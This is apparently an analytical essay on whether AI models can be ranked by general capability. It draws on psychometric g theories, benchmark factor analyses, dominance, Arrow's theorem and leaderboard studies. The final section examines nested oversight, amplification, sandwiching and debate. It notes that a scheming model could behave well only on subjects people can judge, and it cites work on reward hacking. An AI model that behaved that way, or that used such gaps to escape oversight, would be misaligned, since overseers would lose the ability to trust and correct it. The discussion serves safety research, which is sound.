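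The other main argument is that g predicts things people care about. Conway and colleagues list academic achievement, job performance, income, health and lifespan. This makes g useful, but an index can be useful without measuring a single cause. Shalizi imagines combining intelligence tests, fitness tests and ratings of physical attractiveness into one score. It would probably predict success in life better than intelligence tests alone, but nobody would conclude that the three had a single cause.

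*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports three objections to Thomson's model by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few elements. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while scores for repeating digits forwards correlate only modestly with scores for repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of widely shared elements should lower every score. In their later review, van der Maas and colleagues doubt whether all these findings are robust. They also point out that after a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what g is. Candidates include mental energy, processing speed, working memory and brain size.

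### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a third explanation, called mutualism, which they introduced with an example about lakes. Suppose that lakes with clean water also tend to have more fish and more varied plants. Factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality, but biologists would expect it to arise because clean water, plants and animals support each other, not because of one hidden substance. In the same way, a larger vocabulary may help a child reason, and better reasoning may help the child learn words.

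In their mathematical model, each ability xᵢ grows until it reaches a steady level. That level depends on a resource Kᵢ, which limits how far the ability can grow by itself, and on help from the other abilities:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. In one simulation, 1,000 people had 16 abilities each, every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05 and the resources were independent. Solving the equation for these values gives

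xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 resources) / 1.05

The formula for every ability includes the sum of the resources, so the abilities correlate at about 0.51 even though the resources don't correlate. One factor fitted the simulated scores well. The results looked almost the same in another simulation, where the abilities didn't help each other but their resources correlated at 0.5, as they might if g were real.

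As in Thomson's model, people can reach the same general level in different ways. One might have an exceptional resource for memory, another for language, and a third might have no weak resources. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that mutualism implies correlations should build up throughout childhood, whereas g is already stable at age three. The 2017 review cites a published rebuttal, so this argument is still open.

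### Shared bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but replaces his unnamed elements with processes that psychologists study. Conway and colleagues explain that a typical test question requires general attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words or shapes. Scores correlate because many different tests share the attention processes, though no single process is necessary for every question. Tests of the same kind share further processes, which explains the smaller factors below g.

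The theory's formula combines the two kinds of multidimensional item response model, compensatory and noncompensatory. Strengths can make up for weaknesses within a domain, such as spatial skill, but not between domains. Good spatial skill can't make up for weak attention, so weak attention lowers scores on many tests.

Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, conclude that IQ is an index of several abilities and doesn't reflect a general one. Their theory is easier to test than Thomson's because it names the kinds of process involved. But Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original version treated attention as a black box, and that psychologists disagree about which attention processes exist and how to measure them.

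### Differences between people and abilities within them

Even if a single cause explained why some people score higher than others, it might not be a part of anyone's mind. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that models of differences between people don't apply to the individual person. To draw conclusions about what goes on inside one person, a researcher has to model the processes inside that person.

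In chess, an example the 2017 review also uses, the amount of training may largely explain why some players are better than others, but it doesn't explain how a player chooses a move. Shalizi's essay includes a factor analysis of car models, in which the first factor separates large cars from small ones. That factor describes the differences between cars quite well, but it doesn't correspond to a part inside any car.

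*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes g theory as inferring something inside each person from a factor found by comparing people. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputes that the two are separate, arguing that if a factor is a cause at all, it must also be a cause within individuals. Borsboom replies in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this argument shows how strong researchers' assumptions are when they use factor models.

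The ADeLe Team makes a related objection to factor analyses of AI models. Factor analysis detects only abilities that vary within the sample. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the differences between them, so it can't appear as a factor. For example, nearly all current language models can read English and would fail most benchmarks if they couldn't, but a factor analysis won't find this ability. If researchers added a few dozen models that couldn't read English, a large English factor would appear, although the original models hadn't changed. Adding people to the four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had a similar effect.

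The ADeLe Team also thinks language models' very uneven performance across tasks is inconsistent with their having only one to three underlying abilities. But the two findings are compatible if models share the same strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in overall level, as several AI systems in the first section did. Factor analysis would then find one factor, even if each model had many abilities.

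A general factor found among AI models doesn't show where a human overseer belongs on the same scale. Most of the samples didn't include people, and people have different strengths and weaknesses from the models.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness", describes two possible worlds that would explain why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so benchmark scores would look the same as in the deep world.

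In the contingent world, a general factor can appear even if the tests don't overlap and the abilities don't help each other. A company with more money and computing power can improve its models' coding, mathematics and image skills at once, even if the three have nothing in common. The general factor would then have a single cause, the company's budget, which isn't an ability of any model.

The history of AI has examples of both. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but couldn't do anything else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialized programs on many language tasks. Burnham takes the Claudiness dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training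 data may be stronger evidence, although training on that data could also improve unrelated skills.

Krakauer makes a similar distinction between "mechanistic" and "statistical" G. If benchmark scores correlate because the models share a way of processing information, such as the transformer architecture that nearly all language models use, G is closer to mechanistic. If they correlate because of shared training data, or because newer models are better, G is closer to statistical. Krakauer tested whether the same benchmarks still group together in different periods once the general factor is removed. Four of six pairs of benchmarks kept the same sign of correlation from one period to the next, which Krakauer calls a mixed result.

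This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because all four of those correlations were negative, and subtracting a general factor from four benchmarks makes most of the remaining correlations negative anyway. The ADeLe Team's objection also applies here. An architecture that every model shares can't by itself explain why some models score higher than others. At most, it could explain why something that varies, such as the computing power used in training, affects many skills at once.

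Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they found in language models "achievement" rather than "intelligence". They compared it to crystallized intelligence, psychologists' term for acquired knowledge and skills, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued earlier that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. The distinction affects what we should expect from a model on a task unlike anything in its training, since achievement in familiar subjects does not guarantee success in a new one.

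### New tasks and specialized models

The explanations predict different results on new kinds of task and for models trained further on one skill. The percentages and fractions here come from the examples above, so they only illustrate the differences.

| Explanation | Do general scores predict results on a new kind of task? | What happens to other skills after training on one? |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Yes, apart from skills specific to the task | All improve if the general ability rises; otherwise none do |
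| Overlapping elements | Yes if the task draws widely on the same pool, but not if it needs only a few elements | Other broad skills gain about 70% as much when p = 0.7 |
| Mutualism | Poorly at first, better once the new skill has developed alongside the others | Each gains about a sixth as much |
| Process overlap | Yes if the task depends heavily on shared attention processes | They improve only if the training strengthened shared processes |
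| Separate investment (the contingent world) | Only if developers have also worked on that task | Almost no change |

Burnham proposes testing the first prediction with a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data. If scores on it correlated with general capability, that would favour the deep world. But Burnham says it is hard to tell what counts as unusual, because nobody outside the companies knows what data their models were trained on. Burnham adds that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, which could make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are. Shalizi describes the opposite bias in human testing, where psychologists accept a new intelligence test partly because it correlates with the old ones.

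A correlation near zero would be strong evidence against a single ability. A high correlation would be less informative, because tasks that share elements would also produce one. In Thomson's model with p = 0.7, an unusual task that drew on only 30% of the pool would still correlate at about 0.46 with an ordinary benchmark.

We could learn more from training experiments. A developer can train one copy of a model on a single skill, leave another copy alone, and compare them on everything else. Psychologists can't do this with people. If training on code alone made a model much better at chemistry, law and map reading, separate investment in each skill would be hard to defend as the explanation for the general factor. If it improved only coding, the general factor would be a poor guide to any model trained for one purpose. AlphaGo, for example, could beat the best Go players in the world but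 would have come last on any index of language benchmarks.

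## How often one model is better at everything, and what a single ranking hides

Someone choosing between two models usually wants to know whether one is at least as good as the other at everything that matters. They can't tell this from the first factor's share of the variance, as the two invented sets of coding and mathematics scores showed. With more benchmarks, the difference between a strong first factor and a full ranking can be much larger.

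### Counting the pairs that dominance ranks

Suppose there are K benchmarks, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that every two benchmarks correlate at r. The one-factor model then has a loading of √r on every benchmark:

score on benchmark j = √r × f + √(1 − r) × eⱼ

where the general ability f and the specific parts eⱼ are all independent with variance 1.

Pick two models at random. With two benchmarks, the probability that the same model leads on both is

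1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The chance that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better is 50% when the benchmarks are unrelated and 100% when they correlate perfectly. At r = 0.79, the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks in the same category, the chance is 79% (the match between the two numbers is a coincidence). Two typical coding benchmarks would therefore disagree on roughly one in five pairs of models.

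The formula for K benchmarks is simple when r = 0.5. The two models' score differences then behave as if we had drawn K + 1 independent random numbers and subtracted one of them from each of the others. All K differences are positive if the subtracted number is the smallest of the K + 1, and all are negative if it is the largest. Each happens with probability 1/(K + 1), so one model dominates the other in 2/(K + 1) of all pairs. With twelve benchmarks, that is about 15%.

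For other positive correlations, the share is

2 ∫ φ(z) Φ(z√(r / (1 − r)))ᴷ dz

where z is the difference in general ability, rescaled to have variance 1, φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The integral runs over all values of z and has to be worked out numerically.

| Correlation between benchmarks | First component's share (12 benchmarks) | Pairs where one model wins on both of 2 benchmarks | On all 12 | On all 50 |
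|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 67% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 80% | 43% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 71% | 61% |

With twelve benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8 between every two of them, the first principal component accounts for 82% of the variance, slightly more than Zhu found on twelve real benchmarks. Yet in 57% of random pairs of models, each model beats the other on at least one benchmark. With fifty benchmarks, the first component's share falls only to 80%, but the share of pairs in which one model is better on every benchmark falls from 43% to 27%.

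The chance that one model wins every benchmark depends on how far apart the two models are. If one model's general ability is d standard deviations above the other's, it wins any one benchmark with probability Φ(d√(r / (2(1 − r)))). Given d, the benchmarks are independent, so raising this probability to the twelfth power gives the chance of winning all twelve. These are the results for r = 0.8.

| Lead in general ability | Chance of winning a given benchmark | Chance of winning all twelve |
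|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 64% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 4% |
| 1 | 92% | 37% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 97% |

Half of all random pairs of models are less than one standard deviation apart in general ability, which is why one model so rarely dominates the other. A model that leads by one standard deviation wins about eleven benchmarks out of twelve on average, so a ranking by general ability predicts most individual results well, but it rarely guarantees that the stronger model wins all twelve. Rivals released in the same month are likely to be close in general ability, so one will rarely dominate the other.

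These numbers are only an illustration, because real benchmarks don't all correlate equally, scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, and models cluster by generation instead of following one normal distribution.

### Noise and repeated testing

The calculation also counts every difference in scores as a real difference between models. Some differences are due to chance, so the true share of comparable pairs is higher than these figures.

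Noise on one benchmark is unrelated to noise on another, so it weakens the correlations between benchmarks. If a tenth of the variance on each benchmark is noise, an observed correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, between models' true levels. With twelve benchmarks, one model would have the higher true level on all of them in 57% of pairs instead of 43%. If a fifth of the variance were noise, the true correlation would be 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, and every pair could be ranked. So the same table of scores could come from models that all fall in a single order or from models where most pairs can't be ranked.

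Testers can tell these cases apart by running every model on each benchmark twice, with new questions of the same kind the second time. The correlation between the two runs estimates how much of the variance in scores reflects real differences between models rather than noise. If a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with both its own second run and other benchmarks, there is no sign that it measures anything the others don't. If it correlates at 0.98 with its second run but still at 0.8 with the others, most of what sets it apart from them is real.

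A second run also tests individual reversals, where a generally weaker model wins one benchmark. The model will probably win again if it has a real advantage there, and lose if it was only lucky. The second run needs different questions, because the model may have been lucky in which questions the testers chose. Even then, a rerun wouldn't catch a model that had seen the answers in training, because it would have the same advantage again.

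### A majority cycle among three models

When dominance leaves most pairs unranked, people who want a leaderboard have to combine the scores somehow. The simplest method is to treat each measure as a voter and rank model X above model Y if more measures favour X. In the first section's invented table, this method produced a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real ones in results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For formal logic, three models had these results:

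| | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Faster and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Any ranking of the three therefore places at least one model above another that beats it on two of the three measures. Gordienko and colleagues searched through combinations of three models and three measures and found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

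That count shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how common they are. Across all combinations of subjects, models and measures in the main analysis, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Speed and length are also not measures of capability. When all three measures were versions of accuracy, there were no cycles. When one accuracy measure was combined with speed and length, 19% of cases had a cycle. Cycles therefore come from criteria that rank the models differently, which closely related tests of one skill seldom do.

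### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Other voting methods avoid cycles but have other faults. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is unavoidable. Applied to benchmarks, the theorem concerns any rule that takes the ranking of models on each benchmark and produces an overall ranking. With at least three models and at least two benchmarks, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.
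- Its result covers every pair of models and contains no circles.
- If every benchmark puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each benchmark orders X and Y, and not on how any other model did.
- No single benchmark always decides the result by itself.

Majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce cycles. Averaging each model's ranks fails the fourth condition. Gordienko and colleagues averaged ranks for accuracy, speed and length on high school world history, where Claude 3 Opus came third out of 15 models. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude. Claude dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although no score had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

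Dominance also fails the second condition. Unlike majority voting, it never produces a circle, but it leaves some pairs unranked. It meets Arrow's other four conditions.

The theorem does not apply to averaging the scores themselves, as most benchmark suites do, because scores contain more information than rankings. But averaging assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, objected that this makes little sense for measures as different as accuracy and the amount of computing used, and that a high score on one task may not make up for a low score on another. They proposed eight voting rules instead and applied several of them to two older collections of language tests, SuperGLUE and GLUE. On SuperGLUE, three rules put a different system in first place from the one with the best average. On GLUE, the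 human baseline rose by as many as 13 places. One advantage of averages was that adding new systems never changed the order of two existing ones, whereas with ranks this happened about eight times in a typical run on GLUE.

### When the measures fit together

Arrow's first condition is the easiest to give up, because real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Economists have long known of patterns in rankings that rule out majority cycles. Gordienko and colleagues checked how often three of these patterns occur in benchmark results.

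The best known pattern is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that each measure has one top model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. A line from small models to large ones might work, with the smallest models ranked highest on speed and the largest on accuracy. The second pattern, group separability, requires that any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that, on every measure, one group ranks entirely above the other. Which group ranks higher can differ between measures. The third pattern requires that any two measures order at most one pair of models differently. For the first two patterns, the guarantee also requires an odd number of measures.

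In 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures tested, at least one pattern held for all 57 subjects. When every measure was a version of accuracy, single-peakedness by itself held for all 57 subjects in 99% of combinations. But of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, only four showed any of the patterns. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40 of the 80, and on another 21 it gave a single winner that beat every other model. On 18 of the remaining 19, it gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models, defined as the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it.

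A majority ranking can be perfectly consistent even when no model beats another on every measure. In one of their examples, which used questions about human aging, the three measures ranked two versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-4 (November) |
| Length | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) |

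These rankings are single-peaked, and majority voting puts the June version first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version third. But each of the three models beats each of the others on at least one measure, so no two of them are comparable. Someone who saw only the final ranking could not tell that the last-place model is the most accurate.

A test of one narrow skill can rank models very clearly. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 200 small sets of research papers and asked for an experiment that could refute a hypothesis. Another AI model compared the proposals in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 came first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model beat every model below it, and the ranking was the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the results.

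GPT-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on 180 sets of papers and lost on four, with no clear winner on the other 16. If each set counts as a separate task, GPT-5.2, the best of the four models, doesn't dominate DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst. Some of the four losses may be noise in the judging. The claim that GPT-5.2 is better at designing such experiments is about its typical performance, so it would still hold if all four losses were real.

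### A global leaderboard and its subgroups

People vote on the models in the Arena leaderboard, formerly LMArena. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes and separate rankings to votes grouped by language, language family and type of task.

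The global ranking predicted individual votes poorly, giving the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of them. Its top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for particular language families. Grok-4 was in the global top five but came last among the 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa. A Hausa speaker who relied on the global ranking could therefore choose a model that does very badly in Hausa.

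Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Around 70% of decisive votes cancel out because another voter preferred the other model in the same pair. But if everyone agreed that one model was slightly better and it won 60 votes to 40, 80 of the 100 votes would cancel out. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, which makes close votes more common.

Five rankings together cover 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gives the winner a high enough probability. Two exactly opposite rankings with large gaps between models would cover every vote, even if people voted by tossing a coin, because any vote agrees with one of the two. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

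The comparison between kinds of groups is more convincing. Ratings spread out far more when Moondra and colleagues grouped votes by language than when they grouped them at random or by task, which suggests that people who write in the same language agree more about which models are better. But some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, which can make ratings look more decisive than they are. The researchers also acknowledge a more basic problem. In Italian creative writing, a Llama 4 model had beaten a GPT-4.1 model, and o3 had beaten one of the Nova models. The Bradley–Terry fit ranked all four, although nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second.

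### What holds under every weighting

An overall score is usually a weighted average, so it is useful to know which comparisons don't depend on the weights. If model X has scores xⱼ, model Y has scores yⱼ and task j has weight wⱼ, then X's lead is

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)

If model X is at least as good as model Y on every task, its weighted total is at least as high under any non-negative weights. If Y is better on even one task, giving that task all the weight puts Y ahead. So X scores at least as high as Y under every such weighting exactly when X dominates Y, meaning that X is at least as good on every task. This still holds if every task must have some weight, because the other weights can be as small as we like.

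People can often say something about the weights without knowing them exactly, and this can rank more pairs. The first section's table gave these scores for writing code, finding security flaws and reviewing contracts:

| | Code | Flaws | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 75 | 55 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 85 | 50 |
| Human expert | 50 | 78 | 95 |

Suppose a software company is sure only that code deserves at least half the weight. Model A leads the expert by 40 points on code and trails by 8 on flaws and 35 on contracts. Model A does worst against the expert when contracts get the other half of the weight, and it still leads by 20 − 17.5, or 2.5 points. By the same reasoning, it leads Model C by at least 7.5 points. The company can therefore put Model A first without settling the remaining weights. It can't yet rank Model B, Model C and the expert against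 one another, because their order depends on how it divides the other half. A law firm that gave contracts at least 60% of the weight would put the expert first, and both choices are consistent with the scores.

### Weighting every possible task

All of this assumes a list of tasks that someone has chosen. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid the choice by including every task a computer could run and letting mathematics set the weights. They define an agent's intelligence as

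Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, meaning any game, puzzle or other situation that a program can simulate and that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

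Because Υ gives each agent a single number, it ranks all agents in a total order. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A simple program that repeats whatever earned it rewards before would score higher. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

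The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the language the program is written in. Changing the machine alters all the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but even one bit can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds only in environment X and another only in environment Y. If X takes 3 bits to describe and Y takes 4, the first agent scores 1/8 and the second 1/16. On a machine where X takes 4 bits and Y takes 3, the second agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple.

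Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect has almost no limit. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ for a given reference machine. They construct another machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, where AIXI's first action earns nothing from then on and any other first action earns the maximum. AIXI's score there is close to 0, while other agents score close to 1. They also show that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives it very close to the top score. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective unless there is a natural choice of machine, and nobody has found one.

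They also proved that no agent dominates another that behaves differently across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, then at some point they take different actions after the same history. One environment replays that history, then gives the maximum reward for ever to an agent that takes the first agent's action and nothing to any other. Another environment does the same for the second agent's action, so each agent beats the other in at least one environment.

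These environments are very artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the machines they built unnatural. A buyer has no reason to care how a model would do in a world designed to punish its first move. The proof still allows one model to dominate another on any list of tasks that people would actually write down. But it means that "better at everything" can't cover every possible task, so anyone who makes the claim has to say which tasks they mean.

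### Whether "more capable" still means something

If there is no correct set of weights, it is unclear whether one model can be more capable than another overall. Philosophers have studied this problem for words such as "healthy" and "democratic", which also depend on several dimensions. People call one country more democratic than another without agreeing on how much fair elections count against independent courts.

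The dimensions may be measured on different types of scale. Some may give only an order, others meaningful differences, and others meaningful ratios. A leaderboard, for example, may show only the order of AI models, while the cost of a task gives ratios, since one model can cost twice as much as another. The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that several plausible conditions on combining such mixed scales can't all hold at once, which might suggest that overall comparisons are impossible.

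Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. They think the theorem assumes too narrow an account of measurement and of how it limits the ways of combining dimensions. They propose a qualitative framework that allows many methods, and doubt that one method suits every concept. If they are right, impossibility theorems don't make "more capable overall" meaningless, but that doesn't settle which method to use for AI models.

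D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, question whether two things are ever truly incomparable in this way. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. Imagine a long series of people with slightly weaker muscles and joints than Bill's, each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is clearly at least as healthy, but there is no obvious point in between where this changes. Vague words like "heap" behave the same way, since nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap. They find it plausible that, for any two people, one is at least as healthy as the other, and that it is sometimes indeterminate which.

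On this view, the human expert and Model A do have an overall order, but the meaning of "capable" may not settle what it is. This is a good objection to the claim that no overall order exists. The two can still be incomparable in the sense used here, which means only that each is better than the other at something. Both approaches agree that a system is more capable if it is ahead on every task, since every reasonable way of combining the tasks then puts it ahead. Context can settle further cases by narrowing the range of reasonable weights, as it did for the software company.

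### Reporting a partial order

Researchers can publish a partial order without turning it into a full ranking, and *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* describes several ways to present one. A Hasse diagram draws a line between two items when one is directly above the other. For the four systems in the table, it would have a single line from Model A down to Model B, with Model C and the expert unconnected. Another summary is the largest antichain, which is the largest group in which no two members are comparable. Here it has three members, such as Model A, Model C and the expert, so at least three systems each have a case for being the best or worth keeping.

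Another method is to list every total order consistent with the data and count how often each item ranks above each other item. Twelve total orders fit the table, and Model A is above Model C in eight of them. Model A ranks above Model C that often only because it must also rank above Model B, so the count is not evidence that Model A is probably better than Model C. Bradley–Terry ratings had the same fault when they put Model A ahead of the expert.

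Because results are noisy, a comparison of two models needs a third verdict, "undecided", besides "dominates" and "incomparable". Wang and colleagues counted separately the 250 of their 1,200 comparisons in which the judging model didn't pick the same winner in both orders of presentation. They also checked what would happen if all 250 went against their ranking. The top two models stayed above the bottom two, but the order within each pair could flip. A benchmark report could similarly classify every pair of models, calling one dominant if its lead is clear on every task, the two incomparable if each is clearly ahead on at least one task, and the pair undecided otherwise.

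When there are many tasks, testers will often be unable to tell whether one model in a pair is better at everything. Suppose one model is better on all twelve benchmarks, and each test is precise enough to confirm a real lead 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of confirming all twelve leads is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Failing to show that one model is better at everything is therefore weak evidence that the two can't be ranked. To show that they can't, testers need to find at least one task on which the generally weaker model wins, and wins again when retested.

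## Overseeing stronger models in steps, and the ranking this assumes

In nested oversight, a person checks a slightly more capable model, that model checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. Someone choosing between two models doesn't need a complete ranking, because they can test both on the tasks that matter to them. Nested oversight can't rely on such tests, because its purpose is to supervise models whose work people can't check. The argument that nested oversight works has five premises and a conclusion.

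1. For any two systems, one is at least as capable as the other.
2. These comparisons are transitive: if X is at least as capable as Y, and Y is at least as capable as Z, then X is at least as capable as Z.
3. One scale measures the gap between any two systems, so a large gap divides into several small ones.
4. A system's skill at overseeing rises with its general capability.
5. An overseer's chance of success depends only on the gap between it and the agent.
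6. Therefore, if the steps are small enough, they carry trust from systems that people can check to systems that they can't.

### Comparisons within a chain

If "at least as capable" means being at least as good at every task, many pairs of systems can't be ranked. A defender of nested oversight can reply that the developer chooses the systems in the chain, and only neighbouring systems need to be ranked against each other. Successive generations of one company's models, for example, usually improve on most tasks.

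This reply works well for large steps, but the argument depends on small ones. In the previous section's illustration, a model two standard deviations ahead of another in general ability had a 97% chance of beating it on all twelve benchmarks. If a developer divides that gap into four steps of half a standard deviation, the stronger model at each step has only a 4% chance of doing so. The smaller the steps, the less likely neighbouring models are to have a clear order.

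Two systems with similar overall scores can be far apart in one skill, which is a problem for oversight only if the overseer is the weaker one at that skill. In the invented table of scores, Model C averages 65 and Model A averages 73.3, but A scores 30 points higher at writing code. If C oversees A, the small overall gap is weak evidence that C can follow A's programs.

The chain also starts with a person, and people are especially hard to rank against AI models, as the four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed.

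Transitivity is easier to defend. Dominance is transitive, and so is any rule that gives each system one number. Comparing two systems by which one wins more tasks is not transitive, so a chain built that way can form a circle. In the invented table, Model C wins more tasks than the human expert, and Model A wins more than Model C, yet the expert beats Model A on two tasks out of three. Gordienko and colleagues found few such circles among closely related measures, so a careful developer can probably avoid them.

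The ability to oversee isn't transitive, even when capability is. Suppose every system can check agents up to 300 points above it on some scale. A system at 0 can check one at 250, which can check one at 500, but the system at 0 can't check the one at 500. Nested oversight is meant to get around this limit. The first overseer relies on the overseers in between to judge whether the last agent can be trusted.

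### The order that amplification, sandwiching and debate need

Other proposals for supervising stronger models also assume a ranking, but a smaller part of one. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) suggests making an overseer stronger by letting it use many copies of a weak AI system and plenty of time. Suppose the system can't answer whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. It may still be able to give the amount of each that dissolves in a litre, which is 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, and an overseer who asks for these figures separately can work out the answer. The amplified system then helps to train a better agent, the developer amplifies that agent, and the cycle repeats. At each stage, the amplified overseer is supposed to be more capable than the agent it trains, so the stronger system always supervises the weaker one.

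Christiano ranks system A at least as high as system B if people would be at least as happy with A in any situation likely to arise. This is dominance with situations in place of tasks, so it gives only a partial order. Christiano describes each system in the chain as "no better than" the amplified version of the one before it, but a comment on the post points out that in a partial order this is also true of two incomparable systems. The scheme needs the stronger condition that the amplified overseer is at least as good as the agent in every situation.

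Any two systems could be ranked by their average performance over all situations. But an overseer with the better average could still be worse than the agent at the one thing it has to check, and adding more copies of the overseer may not help. Christiano thinks that even a great many people who have never encountered calculus would find it hard to write a very good textbook on general relativity if each worked for only a day.

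Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods before AI systems surpass experts. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a weaker group of people uses a model to match the performance of a stronger group. The model is more capable than the weaker group, the non-experts, but less capable than the experts, whose answers show whether the method worked. The test requires ranking only the non-experts, the model and the experts, and only on the task being tested, where scores can confirm the ranking. The same model may rank between the two groups in one subject and above both in another.

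A successful test in one subject therefore doesn't show that the method will work in others. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ansh doubts that subjects get harder as they go from those people can do, to those they can only judge, to those they can't even judge. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as research on AI safety, and people may be better at it only because they have worked on it for longer. If so, developers could train and test models on hard subjects that people can judge, and hope that good behaviour carries over to a different subject rather than to a harder one. Ansh warns that a scheming model could recognize the subjects people can judge and behave well only in those.

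In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who is less capable than either. The debaters should be evenly matched, since otherwise the better one might win with the wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a ranking of this kind into its mathematics by giving the judge and both advisers one capability number each and assuming that accuracy always rises with it. The paper proves that consulting the advisers can guarantee the judge a benefit only if at least one adviser has a higher number than the judge. But in practice a judge might also learn from an adviser who is no more accurate overall but knows different things, and one number per system can't describe that case.

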